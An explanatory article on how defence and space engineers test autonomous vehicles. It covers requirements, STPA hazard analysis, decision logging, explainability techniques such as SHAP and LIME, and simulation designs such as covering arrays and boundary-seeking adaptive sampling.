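# Testing Autonomous Systems in Complex, Interactive Environments: Space and Defence Practice

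## Why autonomous systems need different tests

Autonomous aircraft, vessels and spacecraft choose some of their own actions. Military and space engineers test them to establish, before anyone relies on them, whether those choices will be safe and useful. An *autonomous* system works out its response to a situation while it is running, whereas an *automatic* system gives a response that its designers fixed in advance. The hardest cases arise in an *interactive environment*, where other aircraft, vehicles or people observe the machine and respond to what it does. Much of the field developed around the US Department of Defense, whose test officials listed missing tools in 2010 and issued a general guidebook in September 2025.

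### How testing ordinarily works

A conventional test programme starts from requirements, which are written statements of what a system must do under given conditions. One requirement might be that a small aircraft must turn for home if it loses its radio link for thirty seconds. Testers take the *system under test* (the vehicle and its software, but not the test equipment) to a test range, an area of land, sea or airspace that officials can close to other traffic. They create the condition, record what happens and mark the requirement as met or failed. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, describes traditional programmes as running the same test repeatedly and checking each response against a written specification.

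American defence programmes test systems in two stages. In *developmental testing*, engineers look for faults while there is still time to fix them. In *operational testing*, typical users take the system through realistic missions before the armed services field it. Space programmes take a similar approach, but most of the evidence has to exist before launch because a probe cannot be brought back for repair. Engineers shake the spacecraft, heat and cool it in a vacuum chamber, and run its software against a simulated mission.

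The method works well on machines that make no decisions. In *Testing Without Being a Tester*, Barton (2025) interviewed the engineer William D'Amico, who worked in the early 1970s on US Army artillery shells that became unstable in flight because they carried liquid. D'Amico explained the instability with laboratory experiments and theory. He then fitted shells with fuses that used the sun to track yaw and spin, and fired them at ranges in Virginia and Utah that were large enough for erratic flights. Shells can behave unexpectedly, but once the theory agrees with the test flights, it also applies to shells that have not been fired.

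This approach works even for a complicated aircraft if testers know which variables matter. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, explains that testers of a familiar vehicle with a new engine or sensor can use *design of experiments*, a set of statistical techniques for choosing a few informative combinations of variables from a great many. The paper argues that this breaks down once the vehicle's behaviour becomes autonomous, because testers may not know what the variables are.

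Range safety also depends on predicting how a vehicle will behave. The Defense Science Board described how officials confine an uncrewed vehicle to an area based on its scripted path. If it strays, they often abort the test, and in many cases the termination system damages or destroys the vehicle. Some ranges use a more flexible method for long-range missiles, calculating the risk to people and property from the missile's dynamics and likely failures. That calculation requires a good model of the vehicle's behavior, which the Board found testers did not have for autonomous vehicles.

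### Automatic and autonomous

Scheidt (2016) compared three ways of controlling an uncrewed vehicle by what the operator has to do. With remote control, the operator acts like a pilot flying a plane. With an automatic vehicle, the operator acts like a pilot using an autopilot. With an autonomous vehicle, the operator acts like a commander directing a pilot, setting objectives and receiving a summary of progress.

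Scheidt and colleagues credit the Defense Science Board's 2012 report with distinguishing a system that gives a designed response from one that uses a designed problem-solving method to find its response at run time. The Board itself defined autonomy more loosely, as a capability that lets an action be "automatic or, within programmed boundaries," self-governing. It considered the long argument over definitions a waste of time and money, since people supervise every such system at some level. The Board later took a stricter view, holding that a system under prescriptive rules is automated but not autonomous (Defense Science Board, 2016).

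The distinction between automatic and autonomous systems determines whether a tester has anything to check against. Requirements can be set out as a table that lists every condition and the required response. The designers of an automatic system had to write that table, or something equivalent, to build the system, and the tester can check each row. For an autonomous system, Scheidt and colleagues wrote, the table is "intractably large", because conditions combine in more ways than anyone can list. They added that solving problems at run time is at odds with writing a table beforehand. This second objection is more fundamental, because a programme that could fill in every row could load the table into the vehicle and would no longer need autonomy.

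The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), a strategy for test research by a working group from across the services, describes the decision space of autonomous systems as either non-deterministic or too complex to search. Either property rules out testing every case. In principle, all software is a table of inputs and outputs, since a given input always produces the same output unless the programmer has added something random. A route planner with no random element will therefore return the same route for the same inputs, but on a live range the wind, the sensor noise and the arrival time of a radio message never repeat exactly. In practice, the difference between automatic and autonomous systems is a matter of degree. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that run on complicated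 hand-written rules as well as systems that rely on machine learning, but it leaves out automatic systems "without complex rules".

Ordinary aircraft also meet unforeseen conditions, but the pilot deals with them. The 2015 working group quoted the US National Research Council as saying that in twentieth-century aviation nearly all the intelligence in the system belonged to its human operators, so authorities could assess the aircraft and the crew separately. Flight testers examined the machine, and pilot training and licensing addressed judgement. Once software takes over part of that judgement, flight testers have to assess it, but the old methods for examining machines do not cover it.

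### Two aircraft and a target

Interaction makes all of this worse. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes a test at Edwards Air Force Base in California with two small, hand-launched aircraft. Both leave the same holding point and search an area together for a simulated ground vehicle driving round a racetrack-shaped loop. One aircraft detects the vehicle and radios its position to the other, which flies over to join in but comes closer to the first aircraft than the range's safety rules allow. An onboard safety monitor takes control, and the two aircraft break off and fly to separate holding points. Testers call a short planned scenario like this a *vignette*.

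If the detection comes half a minute later, the ground vehicle is at the far end of its loop and the first aircraft is already on the outward leg of its search. The second aircraft approaches from another direction, the two aircraft end up on opposite sides of the target, and they track it together without breaking the separation limit. The software, orders and target are the same in both runs, but this one ends in a completed mission and the other in a safety intervention. A team that had seen only the successful run might well conclude that the software handles shared targets safely.

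It is also not obvious that the software failed in the run that went badly. The mission called for the vehicle to fly to the target, and the rule it broke was a rule of the test range. Scheidt and colleagues held that a decision should be judged by its effect on the operator's goals and constraints, not by whether the vehicle took a particular action. By that measure, one manoeuvre can both serve a goal and violate a constraint.

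The Edwards vignette was a mild case because its simulated vehicle followed a set pattern, so only the two aircraft responded to each other. A human driver might hear an engine overhead and turn into a wood. The aircraft would then have to search again, and the driver could use the way they searched to help decide where to go next. The Department of Defense working group called this a cognitive feedback loop and warned that it makes the number of possible situations explode. The group also noted that decisions may depend on earlier events, so two moments that look identical on the range display can lead to different choices. Interactions between small factors that seem unimportant can also produce what engineers call *emergent behaviour*, which no one would have expected from any single component. The half-minute delay above is one such factor, and a test plan would be unlikely to list it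 as a variable.

Scheidt and colleagues at Johns Hopkins argued that to understand the effect of an autonomous decision, testing has to examine how outside decision-makers respond to it, across all the actions open to them. No test can literally do this, but the warning is sound, because a test against an opponent who follows a fixed script measures performance only against that script. The team also pointed out that human operators revise the objectives during a mission, so the plan cannot fix their choices in advance either. They concluded that tests of real hardware, planned by design of experiments, would not be enough on their own. They cited a six-step sequence from the researcher Christoph Torens, which starts with mathematical proofs about the software, then checks the code and its individual units, and moves on to simulation with the real software, simulation with the real hardware,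 and finally flight.

### How the field took shape

In 2010 the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office responsible for the health of its test ranges, published a roadmap for testing unmanned and autonomous systems. It identified seven gaps, which Scheidt and colleagues later listed. Testers needed:

1. tools to predict how such systems will behave;
2. tools to reproduce the complexity of missions and surroundings with assured safety;
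3. tools to assess the systems' effects and capabilities;
4. tools to help write test protocols and test designs;
5. test beds and environments suited to autonomy;
6. reference data that record the true situation together with the system's decisions and behaviour;
7. methods for testing unmanned systems as whole systems.

Prediction is first on the list, and it is the gap least likely to close fully. Two years later the Defense Science Board also asked for models that predict what an autonomous system will do, but it accepted that some uncertainty would always remain and wanted the models to quantify it. Its example was Watson, the IBM program that gave a confidence level with each answer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The Board also reported that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it was fielded. Prototypes had gone to troops first to meet urgent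 demand from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the test community had little practice in testing such systems.

When Johns Hopkins APL demonstrated small autonomous aircraft, D'Amico told Barton, observers asked, "how do we know this will really work?" According to slides from Johns Hopkins APL (2018), frequent requests to "prove" that the software had no fatal flaw led the team to rethink the testing of autonomous systems in general. D'Amico, David Scheidt and Robert Lutz wrote a proposal called STACIE, which was renamed TACE because the sponsors limited abbreviations to four letters.

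Scheidt and colleagues made their case in *Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments* (ITEA Journal, volume 35, number 4, 2014). TACE had to meet two conflicting demands: surroundings complex enough to draw out the system's real behaviour, and a guarantee that this behaviour would stay within the limits of the range. It combined a safety monitor on the aircraft with simulated actors. Scheidt and colleagues say it addressed the second and third gaps directly and helped with the fifth and seventh. It left predicting behaviour, designing tests and collecting reference data to other work.

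ITEA is the International Test and Evaluation Association, a professional society for people who test defence systems and other complex equipment. Recent issues of its journal cover subjects ranging from reliability statistics and cyber attacks to digital models of aircraft, and include interviews and work by newcomers. Contributors include staff of government laboratories and test ranges, contractors and academics. D'Amico has belonged to several of these groups, and Barton, who works for the contractor Parsons, chairs the association's board. People who describe a new test method in this literature often built it themselves, so they know it in detail and have an interest in its success.

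The 2015 strategy took a broader view than the roadmap had. Its working group, which drew on all the services and on outside collaborators including Johns Hopkins, wrote that fully testing an autonomous system was "increasingly infeasible". The group named four lasting challenges: the explosion in the number of possible states, unpredictable surroundings, emergent behaviour, and communication between people and machines. It proposed that engineers gather evidence from the first requirements onward, reuse it in structured arguments for a system's safety, and keep monitors running after the system enters service. It did not expect better tests at the end of development to overcome the four challenges.

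Pentagon test officials held their first workshop on the subject in the same year and others in 2019 and 2022, according to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems* page. *Overcoming the Challenges in Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Ahner, Parson and colleagues, ITEA Journal, 2018) lists eight challenges in assuring how these systems behave. It matches them with the requirements, processes and methods that testers would need, and identifies where those were still missing. It also considers the problem of challenges that nobody has discovered yet.

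The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook lists thirteen specific challenges and two that affect all the others. It keeps earlier concerns such as safety, infrastructure and *coverage* (the share of possible conditions that testing has sampled). It also adds several that are not among the seven gaps of 2010, including ethics, weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, systems that continue to learn, and components whose inner workings testers cannot inspect. The guidebook is advisory, and separate rules govern the approval of autonomous weapons.

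The guidebook attributes most of these problems to the absence of a human operator in continuous control, which shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester. The first difficulty it lists arises in the requirements, well before any flight. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test, and a team that starts from such requirements cannot say what counts as a pass.

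## Defining acceptable decisions and recording how they are made

A requirement for autonomous behaviour can fail by giving too much detail or too little. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook illustrates both failures with a robot arm that has to pick up a tool while avoiding other objects. Engineers who try to specify the behaviour in detail may write that the arm "shall not contact objects" and "shall grasp the tool". These requirements conflict because the tool is an object. The engineers can replace "objects" with a list of things to avoid, but the list will omit whatever enters the workspace later. Other engineers remove every statement about behaviour as untestable and keep only a general aim, which gives the designer little to build from.

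Military planners write a *concept of operations*, which describes how people will use a system. They leave out many assumptions because human readers can supply them. *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter et al., 2019) gives walking as an example. Planners can safely assume that an eighteen-year-old can cross sand, snow and asphalt, because people have a general way of walking, but testers need evidence that a machine can do the same.

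### From a mission to a set of decisions

The department advises programmes to derive the requirements for autonomy from the mission, early in development and with the test team present. The requirements have to answer four questions. For the aircraft that flies over to join the other in the Edwards mission, a team might answer them like this:

1. What decisions must the aircraft make? It must decide whether to leave its own search, which route to take and where to fly once it arrives.
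2. What knowledge does each decision need? The route depends on where the target was and when the other aircraft saw it, where that aircraft is now, the wind, the remaining battery charge and the edges of the test area.
3. By what criteria will the team judge the decision? The team could measure the time until both aircraft have the target in view, the smallest distance between the aircraft, and the amount of ground they leave unsearched.
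4. In what conditions must the aircraft make the decision? The team has to state the range of winds, target speeds and radio delays, and whether the radio link may fail altogether.

The guidebook recommends that requirements state what the system should do, and specify how only when the method itself matters. People who commission a system often write existing practice into the requirements without noticing, and a machine's best method may be quite different. For instance, two pilots might agree that the newcomer always joins from the south. Making this a requirement would rule out good approaches from every other direction. The method does matter when others share the airspace, because they need to know where the aircraft will go.

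The department also advises teams to ask for the minimum capability the mission needs, write down the operating conditions they have assumed, and check the requirements against each other. In the Edwards mission, teams making this check would soon find that two aircraft cannot both fly to the target's position and stay a set distance apart, but they can stay apart while both keep the target in view of their cameras. Storyboards can help expose such conflicts. Developers sketch each step of the mission, and operators say whether the sketch matches how they would actually work.

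### Judging a decision by its effect

Once the criteria are set, the team can score each decision by its effect on the operator's goals and constraints, as Scheidt and colleagues proposed. Goals are usually met by degree, so a faster join scores higher than a slower one. Constraints, such as keeping aircraft 100 metres apart, are either met or broken. Scoring against a single "correct" route instead would penalise the aircraft for finding a better one.

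Scoring a decision by its effects includes luck in the score. The joining aircraft may choose a poor route and arrive safely because the other aircraft turned away, or choose well and lose the target because the driver stopped under a tree. Testers can reduce the influence of luck by repeating the situation many times. They can also ask whether the choice was reasonable given the information on board at the time, but only if they recorded that information.

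Someone still has to judge whether a surprising choice was good. The guidebook suggests comparing the system with the proficiency standards the armed services already apply to trained operators. It acknowledges that a suitable standard may not exist, and that experts have to interpret some of those that do. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the department's advice about methods, since an expert may mark down a good route because no pilot would fly it. The department accepts that judging complex decisions is partly subjective, including when officials certify a system task by task.

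The department recommends documenting the acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment. It makes sense to do this before the test flight as well, and to agree on who will judge cases the criteria do not cover, because people who have just watched a flight go well may be inclined to approve of whatever the aircraft did.

### Three kinds of unanticipated decision

An *unanticipated decision* is a choice, good or bad, that the test team had not predicted for the situation. Such decisions fall into three kinds, a classification made for this report rather than taken from the guidebook or the test literature.

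- An *acceptable surprise* serves the mission, breaks no limit and does no other harm. The joining aircraft might take a long way round and arrive on the far side of the target.
- A *limit-breaking decision* violates a constraint that someone wrote down beforehand. The joining aircraft might fly straight in and pass too close to the other one.
- An *unlisted harm* is a decision with a bad effect on which nobody had set a limit. Both aircraft might follow the vehicle for so long that another vehicle crosses the ground they have stopped searching.

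Software can detect a decision that breaks a limit during the flight, and a separate safety monitor can then take control. An unexpected but acceptable decision and a harmful one that no limit covers may look the same in a pass-or-fail record, because in both cases the aircraft reached the target and no alarm went off. A person has to notice that the aircraft left ground unsearched and decide that this matters. The team can then set a limit on time away from the search so that the software flags the same choice if the aircraft makes it again, though it would be better to think of the limit before the flight.

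### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method of analysing a system on paper to look for missing limits. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it, and the *STPA Handbook* explains it (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Many older methods start from parts that might break, but STPA treats safety as a problem of control, because a system can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold for landing. The computer receives a false touchdown signal and shuts off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air.

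The analysis has four steps. The team first lists the *losses* that the people involved will not accept, such as an injury, a damaged aircraft or a failed mission. It then lists the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in worst-case environmental conditions. For the two aircraft, the hazards include flying closer together than the separation limit, leaving the test area and failing to complete the surveillance. Flying could end in a crash, but it is not a hazard because the aircraft must fly to do their job. The team then rewrites each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as a requirement that the aircraft stay at least the separation limit apart.

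Next, the team draws a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Here the operator sends objectives to both aircraft and receives status reports. The autonomy software on each aircraft sends commands to its autopilot and receives position and camera data. The aircraft exchange messages, but neither commands the other. If neither has a sensor that can detect other aircraft, the diagram will show that each depends entirely on the radio to know where the other is.

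In the third step, the team takes each command in the diagram and looks for *unsafe control actions*. There are four types:

- the controller does not give a command that the situation needs;
- it gives a command that creates a hazard;
- it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops the action too soon or continues it for too long.

Each entry has to name the real conditions that make the action unsafe. "While the other aircraft is circling the target" is a proper condition. "When the software has the wrong position for the other aircraft" is a possible cause, and the team leaves causes until the next step. This suits testers, who can arrange real conditions on a range but have much less control over what the software makes of them. The team then turns each unsafe action into a constraint, and a tester can add conditions that would put the constraint under strain.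 For the example mission, three of the results might be:

| Unsafe control action | Constraint | Conditions to include in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The joining aircraft flies straight to the target while the other aircraft is circling there. | It must not choose a route that comes within the separation limit of the other aircraft. | Detections with the other aircraft at different points on its circle |
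| The detecting aircraft reports the target too late for the joining aircraft to find it. | The report must give the time of the sighting and arrive soon enough to be useful. | Short and long radio delays, with targets at different speeds |
| The detecting aircraft stops tracking before the joining aircraft has the target in view. | It must keep tracking until the joining aircraft confirms that it can see the target. | A joining aircraft that turns back on the way |

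"Soon enough to be useful" has to be defined as a time limit. If the joining aircraft's camera covers a circle of radius *r* around the reported position, and the target drives away at speed *v*, the target can leave the circle in *r/v* seconds. The radio delay and the flight together must take no longer than this. With a radius of 150 metres and a target speed of 5 metres a second, the limit is 30 seconds. An aircraft flying at 15 metres a second covers 450 metres in that time, so for any longer journey a single report is not enough and the detecting aircraft has to keep sending updates. The original mission statement did not contain this requirement.

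The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. A controller might break down, follow a poor decision rule or receive an unsafe instruction from another controller. Its *process model*, the internal picture on which it bases decisions, might also be wrong because information was false, late, missing or misread. In the example, the detecting aircraft might stop tracking because its software treats the message "on my way" as proof of arrival. Leveson and Thomas describe this assumption that an earlier action succeeded as a common software flaw. The team also considers correct commands that the vehicle fails to carry out, perhaps because a gust pushes it off course.

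STPA always considers the worst case, so the analysis includes unsafe actions even when a safeguard exists. The joining aircraft's direct approach therefore belongs in the table even if an onboard monitor should prevent a collision. It is harder to analyse two aircraft that each make a turn that would have been safe if the other had flown straight. The guidebook directs readers to extensions of STPA for teams of controllers. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, applies the method to a single operator who supervises several aircraft.

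Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, argued for using STPA at the test stage, partly because testing creates hazards of its own. The US Air Force did this before neural networks flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, in July 2023. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, explain that the team assumed the networks "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards would cope. One safeguard limited each command to a permitted range. The team realised that it would still let through permitted commands that were dangerous in combination, or a series of them that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. The remote pilot also had no direct indication of what the networks were doing, and the aircraft could be in "autonomy mode" when the networks were not in control.

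The aircraft had already passed its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. According to the guidebook, STPA found another 50 safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. This is good evidence that STPA finds problems that standard reviews miss, but weaker evidence that it works better than other methods, since no second group of experts spent the same time on the aircraft using a different one. The work took three sessions of four, five and two days, including training. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design, because by flight testing the team could deal with some problems only by adding procedures.

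STPA does not give the probability of an accident, and its results depend heavily on who does the analysis. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way of writing the causes in the last step, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to reveal gaps. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but analysts still have to think of the conditions that make an action unsafe, and no constraint will cover a condition they miss.

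### Recording what the system did and why

After a flight, the team needs to know whether the system kept to its constraints and, if not, what went wrong. Scheidt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of record. A *black-box* record (unrelated to an airliner's flight recorder) covers what the autonomy did, such as the aircraft's track, its commands and its radio messages. A *white-box* record covers why, and might include the software's internal picture and the options it compared.

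Suppose the joining aircraft passes 60 metres from the other one, and the limit is 100. The black-box record is enough to establish the breach, but two different faults could produce the same track. The software may have had an old position for the other aircraft, or it may have had the right position and given too little weight to separation. Faster radio updates would fix only the first fault. If the second was the cause, the team might not find out for some time, because the next few flights could go well by chance.

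In 2015, Scheidt and colleagues could compare black-box results with simulations, but they were still developing white-box analysis, which they called a significant challenge. *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems* (D'Amico and Young, 2018) lists both among the key needs of a test system and states that the autonomy's view of the world "must sufficiently agree" with the operator's. With a white-box record, testers can measure how far the two views differ, but someone has to decide how much agreement is sufficient.

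While developing their test system, TACE, Scheidt and colleagues used an algorithm that does no forward planning and calculates each decision as a polynomial function of the vehicle's current estimate of its surroundings. Testers who have that estimate can recompute the decision. Software that plans ahead or relies on earlier events is harder to examine because testers need a much longer record.

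Developers have to build white-box recording into the software, because range equipment can follow an aircraft and pick up its messages, but the values inside a route planner disappear as soon as the program overwrites them. Recording added late may slow the software and change the behaviour that the team wants to test. The guidebook recommends open architectures, in which the government owns the interfaces between components and the design includes connection points and spare capacity for test instruments. Testers can then reuse the instruments on different vehicles. An open architecture costs money to set up and maintain, and an enemy may learn something from the design. Bowers and Thomas describe the alternative. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the networks, and testers discovered gaps in the pilot's information when the design was already fixed.

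### Tracing a fault to its source

The Department of Defense uses the term *cognitive instrumentation* for recording and analysing the whole path from sensing to action. Instruments inside the system log sensor readings, the software's representation of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Analysts plot these data to see where the software was uncertain or made biased choices. They also change the surroundings to see how the logged values respond. The aim is to distinguish between coding errors, poor algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors or other hardware.

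The guidebook divides the path into four stages, observe, orient, decide and act, which together make up the *OODA loop*, a widely used model of decision-making. It does not include a worked case of fault tracing, but a tester could take the 60-metre pass through the stages in order:

1. Observe: the tester compares the information that reached the aircraft with the range's own tracking data. If the last message about the other aircraft was eight seconds old, and that aircraft flies at 15 metres a second, its position could be wrong by 120 metres. That is more than the separation limit.
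2. Orient: if fresh messages arrived but the software went on using an old one, the fault is in its model of the world.
3. Decide: if the model was right and the chosen route still passed too close, the fault is in the planning. The tester can feed the same model into the planning method as its designers specified it. A different route points to a coding error, and the same route means that the method itself is inadequate.
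4. Act: if the software chose a safe route and the aircraft did not follow it, the tester looks at the autopilot, the airframe and the wind.

Real faults may span more than one stage. To teach hazard analysis, Bowers and Thomas constructed a scenario in which an uncrewed aircraft abandons a landing when it has too little fuel for another attempt. The aircraft has no measurement of the crosswind on the ground because the designers considered that measurement redundant. The software infers a strong crosswind from the aircraft's sideslip at altitude, and its decision rule is to break off immediately, whatever the fuel state. The operator has heard that the wind on the ground is fine, expects a landing and does not intervene. No component has failed, but the missing measurement leads to a wrong model of the wind, which triggers a rule with the wrong priority. The scenario illustrates the reasoning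 well, but it does not show that flight logs would have been detailed enough to reveal this sequence.

The department acknowledges that cognitive instrumentation is expensive, needs specialist tools and can produce more data than analysts can handle. The method may also fail to make a component understandable, especially one based on artificial intelligence. The department says resources for the method are lacking and refers readers to research on explainable AI.

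### Explaining learned controllers

Tracing a fault stage by stage is much harder if the software has no separate stages. The networks on the XQ-58A received the state of the aircraft, its safety limits and information about other objects, and output commands for roll rate, acceleration and throttle. A log of the numbers inside such a network has no entry labelled as the other aircraft's position. Engineers trained the networks by *reinforcement learning*, in which software practises a task, usually in simulation, and adjusts itself to earn a higher score, called the reward.

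*Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026), which deals with controllers for the air flowing around and through fast aircraft, argues that a high reward is a weak basis for trust. Before anyone flies or certifies such a controller, engineers should be able to explain which measurements it uses, what it does with them and which physical effect its action exploits. They seek this explanation after training, without altering the controller. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites research of this kind on subjects as different as Atari games and keeping aircraft separated.

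*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) concerns software that advises controllers on keeping aircraft out of a no-fly zone. It includes two common techniques for estimating how much each input, such as speed, altitude or position, influenced a recommendation. *LIME* makes many small changes to the inputs and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula is valid only close to the original case. *SHAP* takes the difference between the network's output and its average output, and divides it among the inputs. If a network commands a turn of 20 degrees a second and its average is 5, SHAP might attribute 11 of the extra 15 degrees to the distance from another aircraft, 6 to the closing speed and minus 2 to the wind. It calculates each figure by revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each one makes.

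For the 60-metre pass, such figures would help most if the logs showed the network had received the correct position. A very small share for the distance between the aircraft would then suggest training had not taught the network to keep clear. The figures would not show whether the turn was a good decision, and they can mislead when inputs usually change together, as distance and closing speed often do. Testers can check the figures by replaying the moment in simulation with the other aircraft 50 metres closer. If the network's commands stay the same, distance had little effect on that decision, even if SHAP gave it a large share.

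## Choosing test conditions in simulation

Engineers who can replay a moment of flight in simulation can also change the wind, the radio delay or anything else the simulator represents, but they cannot try every combination. If a team lists 20 factors for the two-aircraft mission, such as wind speed, target speed, radio delay and battery charge, and chooses four settings for each, there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Running them all at 1,000 simulated missions a second would take about 35 years, and four settings are still a coarse sample of a factor such as wind speed.

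Twenty factors is a short list compared with the one in the Department of Defense guidebook, which gives ten for the weather alone, adds terrain, background traffic, opponents and teammates, and puts the total at billions to trillions of combinations. Coverage of these conditions is different from code coverage, which is the share of a program's instructions that a test has run. A test on one calm afternoon could run every line of a route planner's code and leave all other weather conditions untested.

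A system that makes decisions may pass a hard test and still fail an easier one, so testing only the worst case is an unsafe shortcut. Engineers often test this way because a wing that survives the heaviest load will survive lighter ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that eight autopilots for road vehicles lacked this consistency. In the two-aircraft mission, a very long radio delay might make the second aircraft give up and stay safely away, while a moderate delay might lead it to approach using an outdated position.

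### Designed experiments and covering arrays

The oldest way to choose a small set of runs is a designed experiment. A *full factorial* design includes every combination of settings, which lets statisticians measure the effect of each factor and of factors acting together. With 20 factors it is out of reach even at two settings each, because that still makes more than a million runs. Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, describe the usual compromise, a *fractional factorial* design, which keeps a carefully chosen part of the full set. Three factors at two settings have eight combinations, and a half fraction might keep these four:

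| Run | Wind | Radio delay | Target speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Short | Fast |
| 2 | Calm | Long | Slow |
| 3 | Strong | Short | Slow |
| 4 | Strong | Long | Fast |

The team estimates the effect of target speed by comparing runs 1 and 4 with runs 2 and 3. But runs 1 and 4 also pair calm air with a short delay and strong wind with a long one. If the aircraft pass closer together in those two runs, the cause could be the fast target or the way wind and delay combine. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*. In a good design, the effects that matter are aliased only with complicated interactions that the team expects to be negligible.

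That expectation is often reasonable for an engine or a wing, but much less so for the Edwards mission, where the near pass depended on the combination of the moment of detection, the target's place on its loop and the second aircraft's approach. Designed experiments also usually rely on results changing smoothly between settings, but a planner can switch from one route to a completely different one.

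A *covering array* is a set of runs in which every combination of settings for any two factors, or any three, appears at least once. It needs few runs because each run tests many combinations together. For example, twenty factors with four settings each make 190 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, for a total of 3,040. Each run covers 190 of these. Covering them all takes at least 16 runs, and a standard construction does it in 28. Covering all triples takes at least 64 runs, and standard constructions need no more than 196. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, as Lanus and colleagues note, so adding factors requires few extra runs.

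An array of 196 runs would take a fifth of a second on the computer that needed 35 years for the full set. However, any four factors have 256 combinations of settings, so the array omits at least 60 of them. The method also needs fixed settings for quantities that vary continuously. If the team tries detection times of zero, one, two and three minutes, it will miss a fault that occurs only between 70 and 80 seconds. When a run fails, the team cannot tell from the array which combination in that run caused the failure. If the fault depends partly on chance, the one run that contained the combination responsible may pass.

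Lanus and colleagues apply these ideas to a network of satellites that search wide areas and pass information to each other. They recommend testing for interactions inside each satellite first and then treating whole satellites as factors. At the higher level, a failure might occur only when a storm blinds particular satellites and a link to the ground is broken. The same approach would suit the two aircraft, since the team could look for faults inside one planner before flying two together.

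### Random and sequential sampling

With random variation, the simulator draws each factor from a range, so every run has a slightly different wind and detection time. The Department of Defense recommends automating this to generate many varied scenarios, including some that planners would overlook. Purely random draws leave clumps and gaps, so testers often use a *space-filling* design instead. One such design, the *Latin hypercube*, divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once. Another, the *Sobol sequence*, calculates points that are evenly spread.

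These methods are simple and make no assumptions about the software, but they are poor at finding faults that occur only in a small range of conditions. If a fault occurs in 1 in 100,000 possible conditions, 100,000 random runs have a 37% chance of missing it. Most runs also test conditions where the outcome was easy to predict.

*Sequential* designs use the results so far to choose the next runs. The team starts with a small set of runs and fits a *surrogate model*, a statistical approximation that is quick to run and predicts the results of untried runs, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The team then picks runs that either reduce the uncertainty or look promising for some goal, such as finding the settings that give the best performance. Lanus and colleagues point out that this takes fewer tests but relies on physical laws and earlier experience to justify conclusions about the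 conditions between tested points. Physical laws place few constraints on a route planner's choices. The planner may change route suddenly between two tested points without affecting the results at either, so the surrogate model can give a wrong prediction with low uncertainty.

### Searching for the point where the outcome flips

*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a sequential method that looks for these sudden changes. Johns Hopkins APL developed the software, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), for military test ranges, which can run very few live tests. RAPT searches for *performance boundaries*, places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the result. The half-minute between success and a safety intervention at Edwards would lie across such a boundary.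 A live test far from any boundary has a predictable result, so it usually wastes a day on the range.

The tester first chooses which conditions to vary and how to score a run. In the 2017 example, a simulated underwater vehicle had to reach a goal and then a separate recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, could stand anywhere in an area two kilometres across, which gave six numbers to vary. There were two yes-or-no scores, one for reaching the goal and one for reaching the recovery point, and so four possible outcomes, which the team calls *performance modes*. The search then goes as follows:

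1. It runs a first batch of scenarios at random and scores them.
2. It fits a surrogate model to the scores. The 2017 version used *Gaussian process regression*, which predicts a score for every untried scenario, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the scenarios already tried.
3. It gives each of a large number of candidate scenarios an information value.
4. It runs the candidates with the highest values, adds their results to the model and repeats.

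The information value of a scenario *x* is

I(x) = (slope at x)^g × (uncertainty at x)^v

where the slope is how steeply the predicted score changes around *x*. A steep slope suggests a boundary, and the uncertainty stops the search from sampling the same stretch of it for ever. The tester sets *g* and *v* to favour one or the other.

The computing time for Gaussian process regression grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take a thousand times as long. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) introduced a faster version. It takes the completed runs nearest to each candidate and multiplies the variance of their scores by their average distance from the candidate. A candidate gets a high value when its neighbours are far away and their scores vary widely.

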